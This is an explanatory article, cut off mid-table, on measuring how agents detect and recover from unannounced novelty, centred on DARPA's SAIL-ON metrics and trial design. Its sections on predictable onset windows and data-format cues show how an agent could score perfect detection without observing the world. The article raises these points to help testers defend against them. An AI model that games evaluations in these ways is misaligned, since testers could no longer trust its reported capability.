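# Measuring how quickly agents detect novelty and how well they recover from it

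## What a novelty evaluation measures and how SAIL-ON was organised

A novelty evaluation is a test in which an agent's world changes part-way through, without warning, and the tester scores how the agent copes. The agent can be any program that does a task well under familiar conditions, such as playing a board game or sorting images into classes. The scores cover whether the agent detects the change, how long that takes, whether it raises false alarms, whether it can identify what changed, and how far its performance recovers. The best-developed set of these scores comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US military, ran from 2019 to 2023. Iriarte reported in *DARPA launches new AI program to create systems that react to novelty* (2019) that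 the programme's manager, Ted Senator, illustrated the idea by asking whether a chess program could work out what had changed, and adapt, if the board grew or rooks started to move like bishops in the middle of a game.

### One trial and its vocabulary

One such test uses a clone of the video game Angry Birds. The player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs, which shelter behind structures of wood, ice and stone, and solves a level by destroying every pig. *Science Birds Novelty*, by Xue, Pinto and colleagues, describes the clone, whose contents a tester can alter, and a competition they held on it in 2021. In one alteration, they increased the force with which the slingshot launches red birds.

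Suppose an agent plays eight ordinary levels, and from the ninth level on the slingshot's launch force is higher. Nobody tells the agent about the change, and shots that used to hit now tend to fly too far. The agent plays 40 levels with the stronger slingshot, in a fixed order, with one attempt at each. For every level it also reports a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely it is that the game has changed, and the organisers treat anything above 0.5 as a declaration of novelty. If the number first passes 0.5 on level 14, the agent has played five altered levels (9 to 13) without declaring novelty. If the number passes 0.5 on level 6, that is a false alarm, and a correct report later in the run does not cancel it. The game scores show whether the agent's aim recovers.

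Each level in this example is an *instance*, one scored unit of a test. In other tests an instance may be an episode of a control task, a day of sensor data or a single image. A *trial* is an ordered run of instances that starts in the familiar world and contains a novelty from some point on. *Onset* is the first instance that contains the novelty. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues) calls onset the "distribution change" and assumes that the change persists to the end of the trial. Instances before onset are *pre-novelty*, and the rest are *post-novelty*.

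Two agents go through the trial. The *novelty-aware agent* is the one under test, built to detect novelty and adapt to it. The *baseline agent* plays the unchanged game well but has no way of handling novelty. One baseline in the Angry Birds testbed is Eagle Wings, which won the ordinary Angry Birds competition in 2017 and 2018. A baseline agent's pre-novelty scores show how well a strong agent plays the familiar game, and its post-novelty scores show how much the change lowers the scores of an agent that doesn't adapt.

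False positives and false negatives are counts of instances. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, part of the documentation for the programme's testing software, splits a trial T into its pre-novelty part T_pre and its post-novelty part T_post. In words, the definitions are:

- FP(T) = the number of instances in T_pre that the agent judges to be post-novelty
- FN(T) = the number of instances in T_post that the agent judges to be pre-novelty

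An agent gets one false negative for every altered instance that it takes for a normal one, so the agent in the example has five false negatives even though it detected the stronger slingshot. If an agent never withdraws its declaration, its number of false negatives equals its *detection delay*, the number of post-novelty instances that pass before it declares novelty. A trial with even one false positive is a *false-alarm trial*. A *correctly detected trial* (CDT) has no false positives and at least one declaration after onset.

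### What counts as novelty, and what an agent should do about it

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". These are the assumptions in the agent's model of the world outside it, where "the world" means one specified domain, such as chess or the classification of car images.

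Novelty is therefore relative to an agent. An Angry Birds level that the agent has never seen breaks no assumption if the agent expects levels to vary. Higher launch force breaks one if the agent treats the force as fixed, but perhaps none if the agent measures the force with each shot. Boult and colleagues later built a formal theory on such comparisons. Not every broken assumption matters. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, a 2023 paper on the programme's defence scenario, gives the example of a missile that travels 51 km, which is technically a novelty but most likely has no effect on the agent. The paper calls such cases "nuisance novelty".

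DARPA's definition also doesn't require the change to do any harm. One of the sample novelties of Xue and colleagues doubles the score for wood blocks, which breaks an assumption but makes points easier to earn. Later accounts are narrower. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective that Senator co-wrote, characterises the field by sudden changes that degrade performance. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* includes the same condition in its problem statement: given an agent with adequate expertise, and limited experience after an unannounced change has degraded its performance, find when the change occurred and what revised expertise will restore acceptable performance. Evaluators must choose between the wide and the narrow definition, because recovery can be measured only when the change has lowered performance.

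DARPA asked for agents with three abilities. *Detection* is recognising that something has changed. *Characterisation* is identifying what changed, which in the example means recognising that launch force went up, not that the birds became lighter. *Accommodation*, which some papers call adaptation or reaction, is changing behaviour to perform well under the novelty, here by aiming differently. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. In the 2021 competition, OpenMIND had the best detection score but came fifth of six on points scored in the altered levels. BamBirds came fourth, although it detected the change correctly in only 6% of trials. That doesn't prove that BamBirds adapted, because it had won the previous standard competition and raw points reward general skill at Angry Birds as well as adjustment to the novelty. Testers therefore compare agents with a baseline.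 They can also separate accommodation from detection by telling the agent when onset occurs in some trials (*given detection*) and leaving it to find out for itself in others (*system detection*).

### Who built what

One fault DARPA found with existing research was that researchers tested their systems on novelties they had created themselves. A designer who knows that a game's board may grow can write an agent that checks the board's size. The agent then passes because the designer anticipated that particular change, and the result is weak evidence of how it would handle changes that nobody on the team thought of.

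DARPA therefore split the work into three technical areas. Teams in the first built *novelty generators*, software that creates novelties and inserts them into a test domain. Each team took one domain, for which a capable AI system had to exist already so that a baseline was available. Teams in the second area built the agents. In the third, a government team drawn from federally funded research centres and government laboratories was to verify the agents independently and run a final evaluation on a military application. At least two agent teams had to use each domain, and each agent had to be tested in several domains, which made it harder to succeed by engineering for one game. DARPA chose ten agent teams and six evaluation teams, according to Holder and colleagues.

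The same authors describe a firewall between the evaluators and the agent designers, meant to make novelties unknowable to both the agent and its designer. The software supported this. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) explains that GNOME, the programme's Monopoly simulator, keeps agent development separate from the simulator, so that a tester can inject a change that neither the agent nor its designer has seen. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client’s documentation!* describes how agents on vision tasks communicated with an evaluation server through a client library. DARPA also preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that pick from a large stock of prepared situations.

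DARPA required agent teams and generator teams to agree on a software interface and to revise the classification of novelties together. Despite the firewall, agent designers therefore knew what kinds of change to expect, though not which change would come, so "unknowable" overstates how much was hidden. The Angry Birds testbed, for example, came with twelve sample novelties, and the organisers of the 2021 competition then wrote six new ones in the same three categories, which they kept from the entrants. This is a much harder test than one that designers write for their own agent, but it still doesn't test agents on a kind of change that no one has imagined. Holder and colleagues concede that the secrecy makes results difficult for peer reviewers to verify, but maintain that nobody can build open-world agents without it.

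DARPA planned a 42-month programme, with an 18-month first phase for infrastructure and initial capabilities, and two optional 12-month phases for harder challenges and military relevance. It set example targets for the agents' metrics and scheduled mid-term evaluations partly to revise any targets that proved too ambitious. Demands on the agents rose with each phase. Holder and colleagues report that by the end each agent had to handle every type of novelty in three domains and in the military domain, and that evaluators expected agents to characterise the novelty they encountered only in the final phase.

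### The novelty hierarchy

The teams shared a classification called the *novelty hierarchy*, whose final version has eight levels. The chess examples below are slightly reworded from Holder and colleagues.

| Level | What is new | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things with no will of their own | The board has more columns |
| 2. Agents | Entities that act by choice | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
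| 3. Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| 4. Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's own |
| 6. Environment | Elements independent of any specific entity | All pieces shift forward one square every three turns |
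| 7. Goals | The objectives of other agents | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| 8. Events | Series of state changes that no agent's action directly causes | Captured pieces re-enter the game after a delay |

The meaning of a level number depends on the date of the work. DARPA published its 2019 hierarchy as a prototype and warned that the order might be wrong and that levels might be missing or redundant. In the early Angry Birds work, level 1 was a new class of object, level 2 a changed attribute such as colour or bounciness, and level 3 a changed representation, such as a picture turned upside down. The final scheme includes all three kinds of change in every level, and each level's full definition begins "new classes, attributes, or representations of". A "level 2" result from 2021 may therefore involve heavier wood blocks, while one from 2023 may involve a new kind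 of opponent.

The definition of level 6 also changed. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) lists it as "Rules" and defines it by global constraints on all entities. *NovPhy* (2023), a later Angry Birds benchmark, lists "environments" at that level. In the slides for *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022), the hierarchy ends with "Events", but the list of military examples ends with "Environment". Comparing results by the description of the novelty is therefore safer than comparing them by its level number.

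According to *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023), the levels were supposed to be mutually exclusive, but in practice assigning novelties to them takes judgement. In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the Monopoly team classifies a biased die as a new class of object but is unsure whether it really is one. The military scenario's team found that some novelties fitted several levels and assigned each to the one that suited it best.

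Chadwick and colleagues note that novelty at a higher level of the hierarchy is not necessarily harder to detect, characterise or accommodate, and the programme's teams added separate difficulty grades of easy, medium and hard. The hierarchy is useful mainly for checking which kinds of change a set of trials has left out.

### The test domains and the unit of measurement

Most of the domains were interactive, meaning that the agent acts, sees the consequences and can explore.

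- Angry Birds, in the modified clone described above, tests reasoning about physics.
- CartPole gives the agent a cart to move so that a pole on top of it stays upright.
- PolyCraft is a Minecraft-like world in which the agent gathers materials and makes things from them.
- Monopoly pits the agent against other players in the GNOME simulator.
- ViZDoom places the agent in the first-person shooter game Doom.
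- The military scenario sends a simulated fighter jet to attack an ammunition store that surface-to-air missiles defend, and a typical novelty gives the missiles a longer range than the jet's risk map assumes.

The others were perceptual: the agent labels what it receives and cannot influence what comes next.

- In image recognition the agent sorts pictures into classes, and a class it has never seen may appear.
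- In activity recognition it identifies what people are doing.
- In document transcription, which appears in the metrics documentation of DARPA SAIL-ON, it turns images of text into text.

In its 2019 call, DARPA made the number of examples of the novel situation the independent variable. Its illustrations were the moves an agent makes in chess after the objective has changed and the hands it plays in poker after sevens have become wild. The dependent variables were correct identification of the change and the effectiveness of the agent's response. Evaluators therefore count detection delay and recovery in instances, not seconds. An agent that thinks for ten minutes and declares novelty after one altered game has a shorter detection delay than an agent that answers at once but needs six games. The choice fits DARPA's complaint that AI systems depended on massive amounts of training data.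 DARPA wanted to know how little experience an agent needs, and measuring time would mostly have compared hardware and simulators.

The unit of delay is coarser in practice than the move or hand in DARPA's illustrations. The Angry Birds competition took one report per level, and a level can contain several shots, so an agent whose estimate jumps on the first altered shot gets the same delay as one that needs every shot in the level. The units differ even more between domains, since a delay of five means five images in image recognition and five complete games in Monopoly. Delays can therefore be compared between agents in the same domain, but hardly at all between domains.

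## Designing the trials

The meaning of a novelty score depends largely on choices the tester makes before any agent plays: who writes the novelties, when they begin, how long each phase lasts and what the agent learns along the way. A bad choice doesn't show up as an error in the scores. For example, if the tester picks a novelty's start time carelessly, an agent can get a perfect detection score without observing the world at all.

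### Who writes the novelties, and what developers may know

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes how the Monopoly team ran its side of SAIL-ON's firewall with two novelty generators, a public one for agent teams to practise on and a secret one for the evaluations. The evaluations drew on a library of about 45 to 50 novelties. Every so often the team released a few of the secret novelties for agent developers to learn from and kept the rest for the next evaluation. Each release makes the next round a little easier to prepare for, so a tester who plans several rounds needs a larger library than a single round would require.

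Even when a novelty is kept secret, an agent can detect it from a side effect in the software. An extra die may add an entry to the data that the simulator sends, and an agent could notice the change in format without understanding anything about dice. The Monopoly team trusted agent teams not to use such cues deliberately. An evaluation with a prize or a contract at stake probably needs a stronger safeguard, such as a data format that looks the same before and after onset. An agent that crashes on unfamiliar input can also appear unable to adapt, so the team did trial runs before each formal evaluation to check for crashes.

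Developers still need something to tune their agents on. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, describes an evaluation in which programs use a home's sensors to infer what the inhabitant is doing. The developers of the agent under test invented mock novelties to set its parameters, and learned what the real ones were only after the evaluation ended.

### The layout of a trial

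Pinto and colleagues set out the protocol that most of these tests follow. The agent isn't told how many normal or altered instances the trial contains, and it may learn without limit during the trial. The tester then resets it to its initial state, because other trials in the set contain the same novelty and the agent could otherwise recognize it from memory. Resetting also makes the trials independent, which testers need because luck plays a large part in a game such as Monopoly. Developers still keep whatever they learn from one evaluation to the next.

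The pre-novelty phase needs more than two or three instances, because the tester uses it to check for false alarms and measure normal performance. The post-novelty phase has to last longer than the slowest recovery the tester wants to detect. If a trial has only 20 altered instances, an agent that needs 30 to recover looks the same as one that never recovers. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports Monopoly trials of 100 games, in which the novelty starts in one game and lasts to the end of the trial. Pinto and colleagues gave their Angry Birds agents 100 altered levels.

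Some testers let the agent decide how long the first phase lasts. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let agents and 517 people explore and restart small grid worlds for as long as they wanted before asking for the test. In one test, they had to report when the world's behaviour changed. This design suits a study of how well agents explore, but the score doesn't show whether a late report came from too little exploration or from poor detection.

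The way instances arrive also affects measured detection delay. In the image tasks of DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, the server sends images in small batches and the agent reports on a whole batch at a time. With batches of 20, an agent can't declare novelty right after the third image, even if the novelty is obvious, and it can use the twentieth image to reconsider the first. Any report of detection delay should therefore include the batch size.

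The easiest design choice to overlook is what feedback agents get. An Angry Birds agent can see after every shot whether the pigs are dead, regardless of what it has reported about novelty. The smart-home agents see their running accuracy for the day, but receive correct labels to learn from only after they declare novelty.

### NovPhy as a worked design

*NovPhy*, the Angry Birds benchmark from 2023, shows how these choices fit together. It has five physical scenarios: hitting a target with one force, hitting it with several, and making an object roll, fall or slide onto it. It also has eight novelties, one for each level of the hierarchy. These include a pig or block in a new colour, a fan that blows objects to the right, magnetic wood, inverted gravity, and a storm that starts once the first bird is dead. Every novelty occurs in every scenario, which gives 40 combinations. Each combination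 has one template with the novelty and a matching one without it. A program generates game levels from these templates by moving objects and adding distractions.

Crossing the five scenarios with the eight novelties helps a tester locate the cause of a failure. If an agent fails under inverted gravity in all five scenarios, the likely cause is gravity. If it fails at rolling under all eight novelties, the cause is more likely rolling. A tester who inverted gravity only in rolling levels couldn't tell these two causes apart.

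An agent plays 40 trials for each combination, or 1,600 in all. Each trial has between 1 and 40 normal tasks and then 40 altered ones, all from the same combination. The seven learning agents train beforehand on normal tasks from the same template, so that poor results after onset don't simply reflect a poor grasp of the game. The designers tell these agents when onset occurs. Of the other four agents, three follow hand-written rules and one shoots at random. These four have to detect onset themselves, so only they have detection scores.

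The designers also tested 47 people, none of them experienced players. Each person played ten trials and said after every task whether they had noticed a novelty. Each trial had one to four normal tasks followed by four altered ones. The players correctly detected the novelty in 96% of trials, nearly always on the first altered task.

The human trials differed from the agents' trials in ways that affect the comparison. A person had at most four normal tasks in which to raise a false alarm, while an agent had up to 40. A tester also can't reset a person between trials. With ten trials and only eight novelties, everyone met at least one novelty twice, and after a few trials anyone would expect a change by the fifth task. But simply guessing that the fifth task was altered doesn't explain the participants' result. If one, two, three and four normal tasks were equally common, a person who always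 declared novelty on the fifth task would let 1.5 altered tasks pass on average, and the participants let only 0.07 pass.

### Making the old solution fail

NovPhy imposes two conditions on every altered task. First, the novelty must affect the bird's launch, the motion that follows or the final collision, so that no solution can bypass it. Second, solving the altered task must take a different chain of physical interactions from solving the normal one. In a rolling level with inverted gravity, for example, objects fall towards the sky, so the player has to roll one up a ramp.

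These conditions address a weakness of many tests. If the usual shot still kills the pig after onset, an agent that noticed nothing gets the same score as one that understood the change. When the usual shot fails, a high score is much better evidence of adaptation, but it isn't proof. The designers count the objects involved as part of the solution, so swapping a normal block for a pink one satisfies the second condition. A learning agent that had stopped learning before the trials still passed about two-thirds of the tasks with recoloured objects.

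The designers admit that the second condition makes detection trivial, since an agent only has to check whether its usual solution has stopped working. NovPhy's own detectors do this by comparing the pass rate over the last five or ten tasks with an earlier or expected rate. They detect failure, so an agent could score well this way without recognizing that gravity had changed. Although agents have the information they need, the best of the four correctly detected novelty in fewer than half of its trials.

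As a remedy, the designers suggest a separate set of trials for detection alone, which they didn't include. In these trials, the same solution would work before and after the novelty's onset, so an agent would have to notice the fan or the magnetic wood itself. Whether it should report a harmless change depends on what the evaluation is for. The smart-home agent, for example, deliberately doesn't adapt to changes that don't reduce its accuracy.

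Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) automate NovPhy's rule in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, which tests language-model agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Their pipeline, AGNI, takes a successful run and looks for an assumption it depended on, such as permission to write to a certain directory. A model then alters the environment to make that assumption false. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted one succeeds, and a solver model completes the task at least once. It also checks that the solver's successful runs actually dealt with the change. Across seven models, the average success rate fell by 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points on the three altered benchmarks.

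AGNI tasks can't be used to measure detection delay because the novelty has no onset. The agent starts in the altered environment, and its assumptions come from training rather than from earlier instances. The solver is also GPT-5.5, one of the seven models under test, so keeping only the tasks it has solved at least once probably inflates its results relative to the other six.

### Onset that an agent can predict

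In the smart-home evaluation, each trial lasts 200 days, with one day per episode, and the novelty begins on a day that the software picks at random from days 30 to 50. An agent that ignored its sensors and declared novelty on day 51 of every trial would score 100% correct detection with no false alarms, because the novelty has always begun by then. The 21 possible onset days are equally likely and average 40, so the agent's mean delay would be 51 − 40 = 11 days.

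This blind agent can do slightly better by declaring on day 50, the last possible onset, which cuts the mean delay to 10 days. It can also trade accuracy for speed. If it declares on day d, somewhere from 30 to 50, then

- share of trials correctly detected = (d − 29) / 21
- mean delay in those trials = (d − 30) / 2

Declaring on day 40 gives 52% correct detection and a mean delay of 5 days. For all eight types of novelty, the real agent in the study had a lower share of correctly detected trials than the version that waits until day 51. Its mean delay was shorter than 11 days for only two types.

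The same trick works wherever the window is narrow. The table gives the shortest mean delay at which a blind agent correctly detects the novelty in every trial, assuming every permitted onset is equally likely.

| Test | Normal instances | Altered instances | Blind agent's mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 competition, Xue and colleagues | 0–10 | 40 | 5 |
| Angry Birds study, Pinto and colleagues | 10–20 | 100 | 5 |
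| Smart home, Holder and colleagues | 29–49 | 151–171 | 10 |
| *NovPhy* | 1–40 | 40 | 19.5 |

In the 2021 competition, HYDRA had the highest share of correctly detected trials, 83%, and declared novelty after nearly nine altered levels on average. An agent that always declared novelty on level 11 would have beaten it on both measures. The entrants didn't know the window, and there is no sign that any of them exploited it. But a window is hard to keep secret once a paper has described it, and after one evaluation a team can estimate it from its own logs.

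Holder and colleagues anticipate that an agent might hold back its declaration of novelty, and give three reasons why this shouldn't help. One is that waiting lengthens the detection delay, but the penalty for this is small in a 21-day window. Another is that the agent doesn't know when or whether novelty is coming, so it may raise a false alarm even after a long wait. That holds only while the window stays secret, because every trial in the study contained a novelty.

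Their remaining reason is better. Correct labels arrive only after an agent declares novelty, so an agent that waits can't retrain and recovers later. The blind agent would spend on average 11 of the first 20 altered days without labels, and the study scores those 20 days separately. But it would lack labels for only about 7% of the whole post-novelty period of about 160 days, and this would not lower its detection scores at all. Withholding labels also rewards declaring too early, because an agent that declares novelty on day 1 gets labels from the start, although it raises a false alarm in every trial. The arrangement therefore discourages gaming only if the tester reports detection and recovery side by side.

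A better defence is to make the onset unpredictable. In the smart-home window, the chance that the novelty begins today, given that it hasn't begun yet, rises from 1 in 21 on day 30 to certainty on day 50. If that chance were instead 1 in 40 every day, the average onset would still be day 40, but there would be no last possible day. A blind agent would have to wait until day 119 to be right in 95% of trials, and its mean delay would be about 85 days. Some trials would become very long, so in practice the tester has to cap them, and the trials that reach the cap contain no novelty.

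### One lasting change, or perhaps none

Pinto and colleagues assume that testers tell agents that a change occurs only once in a trial. This simplifies scoring because an agent can declare novelty once and stand by it, and the tester never has to work out which of several changes a declaration refers to. But it also gives the agent information that it wouldn't have outside the test. If the agent takes "only once" to mean "exactly once", it can infer that it will fail if it never declares novelty, so late in the trial it should declare novelty even with almost no evidence.

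If some trials contain no novelty, an agent can't be certain that novelty is coming, and declaring it blindly in those trials raises a false alarm. These trials also test for false alarms over a longer stretch, because an ordinary trial may have very few normal instances. An agent with a 2% chance of a false alarm on each normal level will raise at least one in about 10% of trials with five such levels and about 64% of trials with 50. An agent that seems dependable in a short pre-novelty phase may therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful in a world that stays normal for months.

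Xue and colleagues included ten trials without novelty in the 2021 competition, along with ten for each of the six novelties. The detection award was based only on the sixty trials with novelty, so a false alarm in the other ten didn't affect it. A trial without novelty can't count as correctly detected in the usual sense, since there is nothing to detect. The simplest solution is to report separately the share of these trials that had a false alarm.

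No-novelty runs also show how much of a poor result is due to the change. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents had to work out a hidden rule that determined the best of four actions in each case. Partway through, without notice, a new factor replaced one of those in the rule, and another factor reversed its effect. The agents didn't know whether or when this would happen. In a control condition where the rule stayed the same, accuracy was 6.2 points higher on average, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100. The difference was 14.7 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but close to zero for GPT-6 Sol, which scored only 61.9 with the change. Without the control, a reader might have blamed the change for GPT-6 Sol's errors, but it made about as many when the rule stayed the same.

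Repeated changes would test whether an agent can detect a second novelty after adapting to the first, and whether it notices when the world goes back to normal. A single lasting change can't test either. Repeated changes also make scoring harder because, as Pinto and colleagues point out, it isn't clear whether a declaration is correct unless it falls exactly on one of the changes. A tester could accept any declaration made within a set period after a change. Several novelties at once are harder still, and Holder and colleagues left them to future work.

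Gradual changes are common outside the laboratory, where sensors wear out and people's habits shift. The SAIL-ON tests exclude them because they count only sudden changes as novelty. A gradual change has no first altered instance from which to measure delay. The tester would have to choose a substitute, such as the point at which the baseline agent's performance has fallen by a fixed amount, and the measured delay would depend on that choice. The Monopoly simulator allows a change that starts suddenly but keeps varying afterward. The number of dice can vary at random between three and five from one altered game to the next, so that an agent can't simply learn one new number.

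### Checklist before the first trial

- Give the novelties to a team that doesn't build the agents, and record what developers have seen, including novelties from earlier rounds.
- Run every agent once to catch crashes, and check that the data format doesn't give the novelty away.
- Work out what a blind agent would score under the chosen onset distribution, and widen the distribution if that score is respectable.
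- Make the post-novelty phase longer than the slowest recovery of interest.
- Reset the agent after every trial. With people, who can't be reset, avoid repeating a novelty.
- Write down what feedback the agent gets and whether it depends on a declaration.
- Use tasks whose old solution fails to test adaptation, and tasks whose old solution still works to test detection.
- Include no-novelty trials, count their false alarms, and tell agents that a change may occur, not that it will.

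## Scoring detection in each trial

A trial that contains a novelty can end in a correct detection, a false alarm, or a miss (the agent never declares novelty). SAIL-ON scores detection by the share of trials with a correct detection, the share with a false alarm, and a measure of delay.

### The programme's three measures

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* labels the measures M1, M2 and M2.1. With FP(T) and FN(T) again standing for a trial's false positives and false negatives, they are:

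- M2 = correctly detected trials / all trials
- M2.1 = trials with FP(T) > 0 / all trials
- M1 = sum of FN(T) over the correctly detected trials / number of correctly detected trials

A good agent has a high M2 and low M1 and M2.1. M1 is undefined when an agent does not correctly detect novelty in any trial. The share of missed trials has no label of its own but equals 1 − M2 − M2.1.

M1 excludes the other trials because their false negative counts don't measure a delay. An agent that raises a false alarm and never withdraws it has no false negatives, which would look like instant detection. An agent that misses the novelty has one false negative for every altered instance, so its count depends on how long the tester ran the trial. However, excluding missed trials can make a poor detector look fast.

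All three measures need only a yes or no for each instance. The Monopoly evaluation in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* requires agents to send a binary signal once they are confident they have detected the novelty. If agents report a probability instead, the scorer has to choose a threshold.

A domain's success score can't replace separate measures of detection. For the fighter-jet scenario, *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* gives an agent 1 for a win, 0.5 for a justified abort and 0 for a failure. Its scoring table pairs wins and aborts with accurate detection, and failures with no accurate detection, so an agent that recognises the missiles' longer range but still gets shot down fits none of the three categories. The team also planned to report the share of correctly detected trials and the mean detection delay, which would reflect that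 agent's detection.

### Five trials worked by hand

Suppose a tester runs five trials of 30 instances each, with novelty starting at instance 11 of every trial, and the agent never withdraws a declaration of novelty. Each trial then has 10 pre-novelty and 20 post-novelty instances.

| Trial | First declaration | False positives | False negatives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | Correctly detected |
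| 2 | 15 | 0 | 4 | Correctly detected |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | False alarm |
| 4 | Never | 0 | 20 | Missed |
| 5 | 21 | 0 | 10 | Correctly detected |

The scores are:

- M2 = 3/5 = 60%
- M2.1 = 1/5 = 20%
- Missed trials = 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 20%
- M1 = (0 + 4 + 10) / 3 = 4.67 instances

Five trials are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge an agent. With 3 successes out of 5, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. With 30 out of 50, it runs from about 45% to 74%.

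### Where published versions differ

Papers give these scores similar names but calculate them differently, and some of the differences are large enough to reverse a comparison.

The smallest difference is whether the delay includes the instance on which the agent detects the novelty. Pinto and colleagues leave it out, so their best possible score is 0, while *NovPhy* includes it, which makes the best possible score 1. Counting it changes the delays in the five-trial example to 1, 5 and 11, and raises the mean from 4.67 to 5.67. A reader who knows which rule a paper used can convert the scores by adding or subtracting one.

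An off-by-one error in the onset itself is more serious. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* gives an example run of 40 games with a parameter k set to 10, in which games 1 to 9 are normal and the novelty starts in game 10. But the paper also defines the pre-novelty phase as the first k games, which would make game 10 normal. An agent that declares novelty on game 10 therefore has a perfect detection according to the example but a false alarm according to the definition.

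Another problem arises when an agent detects novelty and then withdraws the detection. M1 counts every false negative up to the end of the trial, while IDN, the delay measure of Pinto and colleagues, stops counting at the first correct detection. Suppose that in trial 2 the agent declares novelty on instance 15, withdraws it for instances 16 to 20 and then declares it again. IDN for that trial is still 4, but the number of false negatives rises to 9, which raises M1 over the five trials from 4.67 to 6.33. For such agents, Pinto and colleagues suggest counting only the trials in which detection is consistent up to the end.

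The most serious difference concerns false alarms. Pinto and colleagues and *NovPhy* state that a correctly detected trial has no false positives. The formula in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* requires only that the agent declare novelty somewhere in the post-novelty part. Taken literally, the formula counts trial 3 as correctly detected, because the agent that raised a false alarm on instance 8 is still declaring novelty on instance 11. The false alarm therefore improves both scores, raising M2 from 60% to 80% and lowering M1 from 4.67 to 3.5. An agent that declared novelty on the first instance of every trial would get a perfect M1 and M2, and only an M2.1 of 100% would reveal the problem.

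The programme's released code doesn't settle which rule applied. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics* contains a delay function, m_num, which looks only at novel instances, so it ignores earlier false alarms. It returns the position of the first novel instance that the agent declared novel. If the agent never declares novelty, m_num returns the first position by default, so a missed trial gets a 1, the same as instant detection. For the five trials, m_num returns 1, 5, 1, 1 and 11.

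| Rule applied to the five trials | Trials averaged | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| M1, with false-alarm trials excluded | 1, 2, 5 | 4.67 |
| The same, counting the detecting instance | 1, 2, 5 | 5.67 |
| M1, with the written formula taken literally | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3.50 |
| m_num, averaged over every trial | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.80 |

A tester can avoid the last result by screening the trials before averaging. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Metric API* lists a separate function for this, which takes the onset, the point of detection and the length of the test, and returns whether the agent detected the change and whether it did so early. A tester can also use the code's general scoring function, m_ndp, to count false positives before onset and true positives after it. A trial is correctly detected if the first count is zero and the second is at least one. The pre-novelty version of this function provides the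 count of false positives needed for M2.1, although the documentation describes that version as not really useful because there can be no true positives before onset. Trials without novelty also need separate treatment, because m_num returns −1 for them, which would lower the average.

This library serves the programme's vision tasks, so its code isn't evidence of how the Monopoly or Angry Birds teams calculated their scores. In vision tasks, the documentation allows ordinary images to be mixed with novel ones after onset. M1 as written counts both kinds, while m_num counts only the novel images. If every fourth image is novel, starting at onset, and the agent first declares novelty on the 17th image from onset, M1 counts 16 false negatives and m_num returns 5.

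*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) measures detection delay in time steps from when the novelty is first observable, rather than from when it is introduced. The two measures differ when an agent spends time in the changed environment before encountering the change. If the rent on one Monopoly property changes and nobody lands there for two games, SAIL-ON's rules add two games to the agent's delay, although no agent could have detected the change sooner. Starting from the first observable moment is fairer to the detector, but the tester must work out when that moment was. It can also depend on the agent's choices, since an agent that never tries a certain action won't observe that its effect has changed. The paper also tests separately for false positives in the unchanged environment.

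Other evaluations include missed novelties in the mean detection time. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) tested an agent on Monopoly with novelties that another team had devised. The agent detected 73.8% of the novelties, raised no false alarms and took 5.86 steps on average. It made each detection in a single step, so the mean would have been 1 if it had not also included the full length of the games in which the agent detected nothing. If the average covers all the novelties equally, those games must have contributed about 20 steps each.

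Metric labels also vary between papers. In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), M1 is the percentage of correctly detected trials and M2 is the percentage of false positives. Its Monopoly agent had an M1 of 100% in eight of nine combinations of novelty type and difficulty, and 80% in the ninth. A reader who took M1 for a delay would mistake these high scores for poor results. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* reports "novelty detection accuracy", which appears to be a share of trials rather than accuracy in the usual sense.

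### Why accuracy and similar measures mislead

Accuracy in the usual sense is the share of all instances that the agent judges correctly. It is one of five standard measures for classifiers that a tester might use instead of the programme's. Here a true positive is a post-novelty instance that the agent judges to be post-novelty, and a true negative is a pre-novelty instance that it judges to be pre-novelty. The other four measures are:

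- Recall = the share of post-novelty instances that the agent judges correctly
- Precision = the share of the agent's declarations that fall on post-novelty instances
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- Balanced accuracy = the average of recall and the share of pre-novelty instances that the agent judges correctly

For the five trials, they give these results:

| Trial | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
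|---|---|---|---|---|---|
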